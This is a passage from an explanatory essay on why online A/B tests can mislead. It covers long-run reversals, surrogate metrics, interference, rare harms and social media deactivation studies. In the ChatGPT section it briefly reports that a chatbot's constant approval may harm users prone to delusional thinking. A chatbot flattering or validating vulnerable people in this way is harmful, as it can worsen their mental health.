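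The internet radio service Pandora ran one of the longest published tests of this kind. Between June 2014 and April 2016, it randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to a control group or one of nine groups that heard different numbers of advertisements. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* that one extra advertisement per hour, an increase of about 28%, reduced listening time in the final month by 2.1%. About 40% of the loss came from people who did not listen at all that month.

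More advertising reduced listening throughout the experiment, but the effect took 12 to 15 months to settle. A 1% increase in advertising cut listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% by the end, so a test of a month or two could have underestimated the loss by a factor of three. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users. The effect on listening also took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

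An error of this size doesn't always change the right decision. With 28% more advertisements per hour and 2% less listening, Pandora would still play about 25% more advertisements in total. The extra advertisements also led more people to pay for the ad-free version. Whether Pandora would have earned more overall depends on what advertisers would pay.

### When the direction changes

Several well-known cases in which the long-run effect was the opposite of the short-run effect involve quality. In one experiment, Bing deliberately gave some users worse search results (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013, *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects examples from YouTube and Facebook, and Sigerson and colleagues describe Facebook's test of sending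 fewer notifications.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Bing used an inferior ranking algorithm | Visits per user rose for three days | Visits were significantly lower after almost two weeks |
| Facebook removed some quality filters | Posts seen rose by about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was above the comparison group's after three months |
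| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |

The best-documented experiment, at Bing, ran for 47 days in early 2011 on 2.2 million users, about half of whom got the worse algorithm. On the first day, those users made over 2% more searches per visit than the control group, because they had to rephrase their questions. A company that treated searches as a sign of engagement would have concluded that the worse algorithm was better. Over the whole experiment, the users who got it used Bing on 0.3% fewer days.

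The early rise in visits could have been chance, so this is weaker evidence of a reversal than it first appears. The harm was also detectable early, because the share of searches that led to a click and at least 30 seconds on the chosen page fell as soon as the results got worse. Bing could have rejected the change within days if it had used that share as the deciding metric.

Song and colleagues also followed about 5,000 users who first saw especially poor results in the fourth week or later. Their visits fell by about 5% in the first few days and by as much as 20% at the worst point. These users began to use Bing more for easy tasks, such as finding a website they already knew.

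The filters against clickbait and low-quality pages built to carry advertisements made the most difference at Facebook. Without them, people saw more posts at first, presumably because clickbait draws people in. The later fall in activity fits the idea that people gradually tire of a feed that keeps disappointing them. The two-year result comes from a book by Horwitz, and the YouTube figures come from an executive's account in another book, so both are harder to check than Bing's.

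YouTube's change and Facebook's change to notifications would both have failed an ordinary two-week test based on time spent. YouTube benefited only because it kept its change running after three weeks of losses. Facebook had to wait up to a year, and in the first month its managers could not have told from the figures alone whether the loss was temporary.

Google found a similar problem with advertisements beside its search results. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain that people who repeatedly see poor advertisements learn to ignore them, while good ones make people more willing to click. Comparing clicks between the treatment and control groups does not reveal this gradual learning, because the immediate effect of showing another advertisement is usually much larger.

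Google measured how users' behavior changed with experience by showing two groups different pages for about three months and then showing both the same pages. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from what users learned earlier. To get results sooner, it also compared people who had seen the new version for weeks with people chosen at random to see it for only one day. Both groups saw the same version that day, but only the first had had time to learn from it.

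After these studies, Google cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, although they do not publish the change in revenue. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, add that learning depended on the relevance of the advertisements and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google could measure both quickly and used them to predict the slower effect in later tests.

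### Predicting a slow outcome from quick ones

A proxy metric is a quantity that can be measured quickly and used to predict a long-run outcome. The simplest proxy is an early measurement of the outcome, such as using the number of days a person opens an app this week to predict their use in six months. Workshop participants said it is often hard to find a better proxy. This approach works less well for rare events such as travel bookings, because most people won't book anything during a short test.

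A surrogate index combines several early measures into one prediction. Suppose a video service wants to know how a new home page will affect use in six months. It first studies past users and learns how their viewing in the first week relates to their use six months later. It then predicts the later use of everyone in the new test and compares the two groups:

surrogate index = expected long-run outcome for a user, given early behaviour and background

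estimated long-run effect = average index in the treatment group − average index in the control group

If each extra hour of viewing in the first week is associated with 0.1 more days of use in the sixth month, and the new page raises first-week viewing by half an hour, the index predicts 0.05 more days of use per user in that month.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this method. The first is that the company assigns users to groups at random, as it does in an A/B test. The surrogacy assumption is that the early measures capture everything about the change that affects the later outcome. The comparability assumption is that early behaviour predicts later outcomes in the new test just as it did in the older data.

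The surrogacy assumption is hard to satisfy because most product changes are permanent. The new home page will keep affecting people after the first week, in ways that their first-week viewing may not reflect.

The older data can also mislead. People with plenty of free time watch more in their first week and are still watching six months later. A new home page may persuade someone to watch another hour but cannot give them more free time, so the index will probably exaggerate the gain. Such errors can be serious. When Goli and colleagues also analysed Pandora's records without using the random assignment, they found that some methods produced estimates that more advertising would reduce paid subscriptions, when it actually increased them.

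The index can still work well in practice. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes one application in which predictions made after the first month were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. Choosing whom to target using only the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the test comparing the index's choices with those based on the true outcome had low statistical power.

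*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging. It examined 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and found that the effects of changes developed differently over time from customers' ordinary behaviour. A difference this large would occur by chance only about twice in 100,000 tries. A model trained on ordinary behaviour could therefore predict the effects badly.

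Hartog and colleagues instead predict an experiment's long-run effect from the later results of past experiments with similar early effects. This avoids assuming that a change affects long-run outcomes only through the early measures, but it requires many completed experiments. They used 20 days of early data to predict a "long-term" outcome only 55 days after the start.

Past experiments can also mislead by making early gains appear to predict later ones. If a treatment group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, its early and late figures will both be high, even if the change was useless. Splitting each past test in two reduces this error and helps companies correct overestimated gains.

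Netflix judges proxies by the decisions they lead to. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to compare the long-run gains from different launch rules. A new proxy did better than the old one, and Netflix adopted it. This is sensible because a proxy can give the wrong exact size for an effect and still lead to the right decisions about which changes to launch.

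### How a proxy can rise while the outcome falls

An average can improve even when a change harms the people most likely to leave. Suppose a video service has 900 loyal subscribers and 100 who are close to cancelling. After it introduces a new home page, the loyal subscribers watch an extra hour a week and the others watch half an hour less. Average viewing rises by 0.85 hours a week, but ten of the 100 cancel because of the change.

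Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox, and *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives a similar example without numbers. In that example, more viewing makes each person less likely to cancel, but the average gives too much weight to people who would have stayed anyway. A model that treated the two groups separately could avoid the mistake if the company could tell which people belonged to which.

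Measuring later behaviour doesn't always reveal the loss either. Simionato (2026) points out in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* that a change can look good early and neutral later but still reduce total value because it drives some users away. The company has to count the lost use from users who left as well as the behaviour of those who remain.

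A proxy can also stop predicting the outcome when employees find a way to raise it directly. A workshop participant gave the example of a company whose past tests show that use after seven days predicts use after 60. A team then sends people a notification every seven days. More people open the app on the seventh day, but they are responding to the notification, so their visit doesn't reliably predict whether they will still use the app two months later.

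Sigerson and colleagues warn against using a proxy learned from one kind of change to judge another kind. Participants preferred simple proxies to complex indices, because managers need to understand why a figure moved before they can decide whether to trust it.

### Few long experiments, and fewer about welfare

A company needs to run at least some long tests to check its predictions. One way is to keep a holdout, a group of users who stay on an older version for months. Cunningham and colleagues report that teams often have goals for 6 to 12 months and measure their progress against such a group. This comparison gives the combined effect of all the team's changes, so it avoids the error of adding up exaggerated wins, but it doesn't show which change was responsible.

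Some holdouts last for years. In 2016, Twitter began keeping a group of users on a chronological feed. A 2022 paper cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Ranking posts by predicted engagement can therefore affect use for much longer than a normal test runs.

Holdouts require engineers to maintain the old version and keep some users from getting improvements. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, writes that for these reasons companies often cannot keep a control group on an old language model.

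Companies run few long experiments and usually reserve them for important changes. Sigerson and colleagues identified seven platforms that had tested a single feature for at least three months. Companies stop tests of ordinary changes early if the effects are very large. Short tests also overrepresent frequent users. Someone who opens an app every day will certainly appear in a one-week test, while someone who opens it once a month has only about a one-in-four chance.

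This selection makes it hard to know how rare reversals are. Workshop participants thought published work exaggerates how common they are because they make interesting stories. But companies tend to stop tests that look bad, so they seldom find out whether an early loss would have become a gain, as one did at YouTube. The evidence that reversals are rare is therefore stronger for changes that look good at first than for changes that look bad. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

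Even the long experiments mostly measure later use or revenue. In Facebook's notification test, people eventually spent more time on the app, but engagement can rise while welfare falls. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* is a rare attempt to measure welfare directly, in which Collis uses a nine-year Facebook holdout to study how ads affect the people who see them.

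## Which harms can a correctly run test fail to detect?

A company can choose a sensible deciding metric, run its test for months, analyse the result correctly, and still launch a change that does serious harm. The harm may be too rare to distinguish from chance. It may reach the control group, so that comparing the two groups hides it. Some losses are tiny in each launch but add up to a large loss over hundreds of launches. A test measures an average over the people who took part, so it can hide harm to a minority of them and usually misses harm to people outside the test.

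### Harms too rare to stand out

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) put this at about 560,000 of 800 million weekly users in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Many of them might have had the same symptoms without a chatbot, so the figure does not measure harm caused by ChatGPT.

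Now suppose a new version raised the share by a tenth, from 0.07% to 0.077%. This rise is hypothetical, but at 800 million users it would affect another 56,000 people. By the sample-size rule used for the checkout button, the number of users needed in each group is:

n ≈ 16 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 / 0.00007² ≈ 2.3 million

| Relative rise to detect | Users per group | Extra people affected at 800 million users |
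|---|---|---|
| 20% | 571,000 | 112,000 |
| 10% | 2.3 million | 56,000 |
| 5% | 9.1 million | 28,000 |
| 1% | 228 million | 5,600 |

The shop's test had 121,600 customers in each group. In a chatbot test of that size, about 85 people in the control group and 94 in the treatment group would show signs of psychosis or mania. Chance alone often produces a gap of 13 people, so a gap of nine would give nobody reason to worry.

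OpenAI had enough users for a larger test. Two groups of 2.3 million would together have been about 0.6% of its weekly users, and the new version would have affected about 160 extra people during the test. A chatbot with a million users would have too few for this test.

The calculation also assumes that the company can identify every affected person. OpenAI has to search conversations for signs of distress, and it says that a system sensitive enough to find most real cases will also raise false alarms. If the system finds 80% of affected users and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, almost two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. A 10% rise in real cases then increases the number of users flagged by only 3.6%, and the test needs about 8 million users per group to detect that increase.

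Even a test with many users can miss a harm that the company isn't looking for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that earlier in 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Such cases can reveal a harm that no metric covers, but they can't show how common it is or how often the chatbot caused it.

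Because these conversations are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models before release on conversations chosen to be difficult. In one set of more than 1,000, an automatic grader judged that an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. A thousand conversations are enough to detect a difference that large. But OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Even the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The tests also measure only the chatbot's answers, so they can't show what happens to people who read them.

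### When one group takes from the other

Suppose a travel site has 100 hotel rooms for a busy weekend, and all of them will sell regardless of what the site does. It gives half its users a faster booking page. They book 55 rooms, which leaves 45 for the control group, so the site measures a gain of 22%. Once everyone has the faster page, the site still sells 100 rooms, so the true gain is zero.

This is interference, an effect of one user's treatment on other users. The control group would have booked 50 rooms if nobody had the new page. It lost five of them to the treatment group, and the site counted that loss as evidence in favour of the change. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from food delivery. If a new feature makes people order faster, they use up the available drivers, and the control group waits longer.

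Interference can even make a harmful change look profitable. *Price Experimentation* (Dhaouadi, Johari and colleagues, 2023) shows that a pricing test can get the direction of an effect wrong, so that a company reduces its profit by following the result. Suppose every product in a shop sells ten units a day at a profit of $4 each. The shop cuts the price of half its products by $1. Each of these now sells five more units a day, one to a new buyer and four to people who would otherwise have bought a product in the other half. The cheaper products now earn $45 a day each and the others earn $24, so the price cut looks profitable. If the shop then cuts every price, there are no full-price products left to take sales from. Each product sells 11 units a day and earns $33, less than the original $40.

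Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured the size of the problem at Airbnb. In March 2019 the company tested a higher platform fee on a sample of 2.6 million listings. The researchers clustered listings that tended to appear in the same searches, because those listings compete for the same guests. Airbnb then assigned the higher or lower fee to each listing separately in a quarter of the clusters, and to whole clusters in the rest.

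When listings were assigned separately, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. When whole clusters were assigned together, the estimated reduction was 0.277. About 20% of the first estimate therefore came from interference, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Guests who avoided the higher fee could book a competing listing in the control group, which widened the gap between the groups. Holtz and colleagues treat 20% as a minimum because guests can also choose between listings in different clusters. They cite two earlier studies that suggest ordinary marketplace tests can overstate effects by up to 100%.

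### Randomising clusters and whole markets

The travel site could avoid most of the interference by assigning page versions to cities instead of users. Everyone looking for a room in Lyon would get the faster page, and everyone looking in Bordeaux would get the old one. Few people choose between the two cities for the same trip, so bookings in one would hardly affect the other. If both cities sold all their rooms, the site would correctly find no gain.

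Assigning whole cities or clusters reduces statistical power. A test in 40 cities has only 40 units to assign, even if millions of people use the site, and a festival in one city can change the result. Smaller clusters give the company more units but allow more interference between them. Airbnb had 5,960 clusters of about 330 listings each in the part of its experiment that used whole clusters. That part contained three times as many listings as the part that assigned listings individually, but its estimate was only slightly more precise. Judging by the published margins of error, clustering required between two and three times as many listings for the same precision.

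Clustering is not always worthwhile. In simulations based on Airbnb data, *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) found that it removed as much as 62% of the bias but made the estimates much noisier. A noisy test may miss small improvements, which can be worth millions of dollars to a marketplace. A company might reasonably prefer a precise but slightly biased estimate if it knows roughly how large the bias is.

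Companies can also switch an entire market between the old and new versions at random times. This works less well when customers take longer to decide than the time between switches. Airbnb's guests often visit the site several times over days or weeks before they book, so someone could see both versions before deciding.

Another design assigns buyers and sellers separately, and applies the change only when a treated buyer looks at a treated seller's listing. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) proposes a new way to correct for interference in these tests, using the pairs in which only the buyer or only the seller is treated. In its mathematical model, when the effect is small, the new estimate is always too low and an existing one is always too high. A company could therefore calculate both to get a range for the true effect, if the model describes its market well.

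On social networks, interference is more likely to hide a harm than to exaggerate a gain. Suppose a new ranking system encourages people in the treatment group to post more insults. Their friends in the control group read the insults and reply with their own. The site becomes more hostile for both groups, but the measured difference between them stays small.

Facebook deals with this by grouping people who interact with one another and assigning each group as a whole. By default, it also assigns some people individually in the same experiment. If the two methods give clearly different results, the company knows that people are affecting one another. Karrer and colleagues describe two experiments in which these effects were substantial, but they don't claim that grouping solves the whole problem, since people also have friends in other groups.

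Small tests can also miss the effects of features that people use together. If Facebook gave a new two-player game to a random 1% of its users, only one in 10,000 pairs of friends could play it together. The test would provide little evidence about what happens when everybody has the game, such as people having more fun or feeling more pressure to join in.

### Using a platform because others do

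An ordinary test shows what happens when one person's version changes and most other people carry on as before. But people may use a social network partly because everyone else is there, even if they would prefer that nobody used it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on this with more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers asked students who used TikTok or Instagram how much they would have to be paid to give up the platform for four weeks. They told the students that their answers could affect real payments, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

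| Situation | TikTok users, average | Instagram users, average |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits and everyone else stays | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| The student quits after the researchers ask other participants at the university to quit too | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| All participants at the university quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

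The average TikTok user would want $55 to quit while others stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone to quit together. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay for such a shutdown, as would 46% of Instagram users. Users who wished they could shut a platform down for everyone most often said they kept using it for fear of missing out.

A company that looked only at individual choices would conclude that TikTok made these students better off. An A/B test has the same limitation, because it leaves most of each student's friends on the platform. Even a test on whole groups of friends usually compares two versions of the platform, so it does not show what their lives would be like without it.

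The prices are less certain than they appear in the table. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), a longer account, reports that only 57% of people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey chose to take part in the study of quitting. The researchers promised to carry out the joint shutdown only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%. Students who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform, so doubt about the shutdown may have made the result look weaker than it should.

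The answers also depend on the question. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for a joint four-week break, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Some people may want a month off without wanting the app to disappear. A general dislike of technology doesn't explain the results well, because only 5% of respondents wanted a world without map apps. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes research at UNSW Business School, which similarly concluded that people can stay on a harmful platform because being left out is worse.

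### Small losses that add up

Suppose 20% of the shop's customers return within a month, and the shop uses this share as a guardrail metric. It launches 200 changes that each lower the share by 0.05% of its value. Together they lower it from 20% to roughly 18%. The shop would need 256 million customers in each group to detect one of these losses, so every launch would appear harmless. A platform that runs 10,000 tests a year and ships a tenth of the changes would reach 200 launches in less than three months.

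This calculation is hypothetical, and it assumes that every change moves the share in the same direction. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the share by 0.05%, most of the effects would cancel out, and the total change after 200 launches would usually be within about 1.4% of zero.

Companies have reasons to make many small sacrifices in the same direction. A team that ships a change because it improves the deciding metric will usually accept a guardrail loss too small to be statistically significant. Bing's teams, for example, accept small slowdowns. If 200 features each added two milliseconds, the page would take 0.4 seconds longer to load. At the rate Bing measured when it deliberately slowed its pages, that delay would reduce revenue by about 2.4%.

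A holdout makes such a loss much easier to see. If the shop kept some customers on the version from before the 200 launches, about 7,000 customers in each group would be enough to detect the combined fall in return visits. But if other changes raised return visits by just as much, the holdout would show no loss even though some launches had done damage. Sigerson and colleagues list how to separate the effects of individual changes in long experiments as an open problem.

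The shop could also limit the total damage in advance. It could give all its teams a shared allowance of, say, 50 milliseconds of slowdown a year, instead of judging each slowdown by itself. This works only for losses that someone can measure or predict reasonably well, so page speed is easier to protect this way than customers' trust.

### What an average hides

Suppose 1% of the shop's customers are blind and use software that reads web pages aloud. The new checkout button has no text for the software to read, so these customers can't buy anything. Other customers like the button, and their purchase rate rises from 5% to 5.15%. The overall rate still rises by about 2%, so the shop launches the change.

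In a test with 121,600 customers per group, blind customers would make about 61 purchases with the old button and none with the new one. The difference would be obvious if the shop compared those customers separately, but it couldn't do so from its records because websites generally can't tell who uses a screen reader. Trying the page with a screen reader beforehand would find the fault without an A/B test.

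Smaller harms are hard to find even when a company knows who belongs to each group. To detect a 5% fall in purchases among a group that makes up 5% of its customers, the shop would need about 2.4 million customers in each half of the test. If it also checked 20 groups, it would have to account for false alarms from making many comparisons.

A test of only the people most at risk would need fewer users. Mental health professionals told The New York Times that people prone to delusional thinking were among those most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant approval, and studies suggest such people could make up 5% to 15% of the population. If they were 5% of ChatGPT's users and accounted for all possible cases of psychosis or mania, the rate among them would be 1.4%. A test would then need about 113,000 of them per group to detect a 10% rise, instead of 2.3 million ordinary users. But OpenAI would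 first have to identify them, and it would be very hard to justify deliberately giving them a version that might make them ill.

Dividing people into smaller groups never fully solves the problem, because each group's result is still an average. A change with no average effect may have had no effect on anyone, or may have helped half the people and hurt the other half equally. Nobody can tell which from the averages alone, because each person gets only one version.

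### People the test leaves out

Short tests give extra weight to frequent users, which can make a change look better than it is. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, imagine a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two-thirds of them daily users. Suppose a redesign raises satisfaction by one point among daily users and lowers it by one point among the others. The average effect on all 200 is zero, but the test would show a gain of a third of a point.

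Running the test for a week would almost remove the bias in this example, because nearly everyone would visit at least once. But many people visit real websites much less often. Wang and colleagues show that, for common patterns of use, the bias is roughly proportional to 1/k, where k is the number of days in the test, so doubling the length of the test only roughly halves the bias.

One proposed correction is to leave out one day of data at a time, see how much the estimate changes, and use this to predict the result of a much longer test. In a simulated 14-day test with a true effect of 0.333, the ordinary estimate was too high by 0.022 and the corrected one was too low by 0.002. The method assumes that the change being tested does not affect how often people visit, so it is unsuitable for many features designed to bring them back.

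A short test's bias toward heavy users does not always hide harm. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, but if it did, a short test would include a larger share of the people at risk. A short test is more likely to miss the harm from a redesign that confuses people who log in once a month to pay a bill.

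Tests of a product usually leave out people who never use it, because the company has no version to assign them and no record of what they do. These people can still be worse off because others use the product. In the student experiment, 83% of participants who did not use TikTok were willing to pay for everyone at their university to give it up for four weeks.

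## What if a metric rises because users are worse off?

A bug in a Bing test once gave users in the treatment group very poor search results. Searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, both metrics that mattered greatly to Microsoft's executives. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) use the case in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* to ask what a search engine should count as success. The harm affected the whole treatment group, so it was neither rare nor hidden in an average, and it caused the metrics to rise.

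### Why bad results raised Bing's revenue

People who can't find an answer search again, so the number of searches goes up. They also click on more ads, because ads look more useful next to poor results. Together, the two figures imply that Bing earned roughly 18% more from each search.

Bing's long-term goals were a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. These goals are sensible over several years, since people tend to move to the search engine that serves them best. In a short test, however, the company could make progress on both by making its product worse.

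To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

The total number of searches equals the number of users times sessions per user times searches per session, where a session begins with a search and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be used to compare the groups in an A/B test, because random assignment fixes it. Searches per session is ambiguous, because more searches can mean that people are struggling, while fewer can mean that they found the answer quickly or gave up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often.

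The figures below are invented, but the total rises by about as much as it did in Bing's test.

| | Normal results | Poor results | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | 10 | 9.6 | −4% |
| Searches per session | 2 | 2.3 | +15% |
| Searches per user | 20 | 22.1 | +10% |

Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would launch the faulty version. Kohavi and colleagues do not report what happened to sessions per user in the real case, but Bing's experiment with deliberately worse results followed this pattern. This is why Bing's deciding metric includes sessions per user as well as revenue.

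Amazon made a similar mistake with pop-up advertisements, which won their A/B tests because they raised revenue at first. Linden (2012) recalls that the ads stayed on the site for months, until the company could show that they made customers less happy and reduced revenue in the long run.

Return visits are a good sign for a search engine because a search has a natural end, and someone who got a bad answer can take the next question to another search engine. A social media feed has no task to finish, so a person who opens it ten times a day may enjoy it or may be unable to stop.

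### Facebook looks for better engagement

In 2018 Facebook changed its news feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends. The company was trying to replace a crude measure of engagement with one closer to what people value.

Cunningham and colleagues collect the results from leaked internal documents. In one test, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Large surveys found little or no significant change in whether people were satisfied with their feed, found it relevant, or saw posts from people who mattered to them. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare the new ranking with a six-month holdout and found no difference in general well-being.

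If half of the people were in each group, the well-being survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations, which would move someone in the middle of the population up by less than one percentile. The new ranking therefore probably did little, on average, for the well-being of the people who received it.

The survey could not rule out effects that reached both groups. For example, publishers adapt their posts to rank higher, and people in the holdout read those posts too.

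Interactions can also be hostile. Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and they rated the posts with the widest reach worse than average. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to decide which political posts to promote, apparently because it had decided that these interactions were a poor guide to the posts' value.

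### What Twitter users said they wanted

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension that participants installed collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the researchers also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, so they judged the tweets and not the feeds.

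The table shows how the tweets that Twitter selected differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's selection was also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, and it left readers with a lower opinion of the other side. Readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the selection to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test their rankings for whether people come back and that pleasant feelings should bring them back.

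Twitter's own A/B tests had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. Judged by people's stated wishes, it chose slightly better tweets overall but worse political tweets. The study is good evidence that engagement can mislead a company about one kind of content, but it doesn't show that people disliked the ranked feed overall.

Ranking by what people say they want also has a drawback. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's tweets this way, the top ten contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because tweets from the reader's political opponents had disappeared. Hostility *towards* those opponents stayed about the same.

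The participants were younger than Twitter's users overall and more likely to be Democrats, and they rated only about twenty tweets each time they took part. The study also captured single moments, so it couldn't measure how the ranking changes what people write over the years. A feed of the latest tweets is also an imperfect baseline. Cunningham and colleagues note that when researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds in 2020, the share of untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The companies' usual rankings filtered for quality as well as predicting engagement.

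### Paying people to leave

Researchers have tested whether people are better off with a platform by paying randomly chosen users to leave it. In 2018, economists recruited 2,743 American Facebook users for one such experiment. Those who left for four weeks reported greater life satisfaction and more time with their families, but most went back afterwards, according to Space Daily's *When economists paid about 2,800 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts* (2026).

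Two of the same economists later led a much larger study with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) describes its two experiments, one on each platform, before the 2020 US election. All participants used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off it for the first week only.

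Giving the control group a short break was a clever precaution, since people who leave social media for a study may report feeling better because they think the researchers expect it. Both groups had left, so the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks away. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

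| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| p-value | Below 0.01 | 0.016 |
| p-value corrected for the study's other outcomes | Below 0.01 | 0.14 |

These effects are small. The Facebook result would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In an earlier version of the paper, Allcott and colleagues (2025) compare both results with the average improvement from psychological interventions, which is 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook produced about a fifth of that improvement. The Instagram result is less certain, because after the correction it missed the 5% threshold the researchers had set in advance.

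The effects may be larger for some groups than the averages show. The Facebook improvement seems to come from people over 35, and the Instagram one from women under 25. But the researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the results need confirmation.

The experiments may understate what people would gain from leaving. Participants who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved in other phone apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it there. The Instagram experiment therefore compares Instagram with other apps rather than with time off the phone. Some people also answered the final survey up to two weeks after they had regained their accounts, so their answers about the "past four weeks" covered time when they could use the platform again.

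Other features of the study could have exaggerated the benefit. Someone who relies on Facebook to run a business or keep up with distant relatives would probably have refused $25 a week, and the results don't cover such people. The weeks before an election may also be an unusually good time to be away from the news, although the effect was no larger among more politically active people.

These six weeks would count as a complete loss of the user on an engagement metric, yet the people who stayed away felt slightly better on average. This result is enough to reject the idea that more use always means happier users, but it only weakly supports the claim that these platforms make most adults miserable.

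### What Meta's own research found

Meta also studied the question privately in a 2020 project called Mercury, working with the survey company Nielsen to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. The results became public through a lawsuit by American school districts. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others.

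The school districts say Meta then cancelled further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company, while employees privately assured a senior executive that the findings were valid. Meta says that it stopped the project because the method was flawed, and that the lawsuit relies on selective quotations.

Meta's objection could be fair. People who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and answer accordingly. Allcott and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by giving both groups a break, and their better-controlled experiment still pointed in the same direction. Horwitz gives neither the number of people in Mercury nor the size of the effects, so Mercury adds little to what the published study shows about Facebook and matters more as evidence of what Meta knew. Meta did not suppress all such research, since it took part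 in the election study and agreed that it could not block the results.

Testimony in another case shows how engagement can influence decisions about safety. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, worked on Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, which suggests a ten-minute pause after a long session. He testified that about two in every 1,000 teenage users used the company's tools against excessive use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). Instagram rejected a proposal to turn the reminder on for everyone by default because it expected its core metrics to fall, and managers feared having to explain the fall to their superiors.

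In effect, Instagram treated engagement as a guardrail metric and rejected a feature meant to reduce engagement. One former employee's account isn't enough to show how often this happened. The school districts allege more broadly that Meta blocked tests of safety features it thought might harm growth, which Meta disputes.

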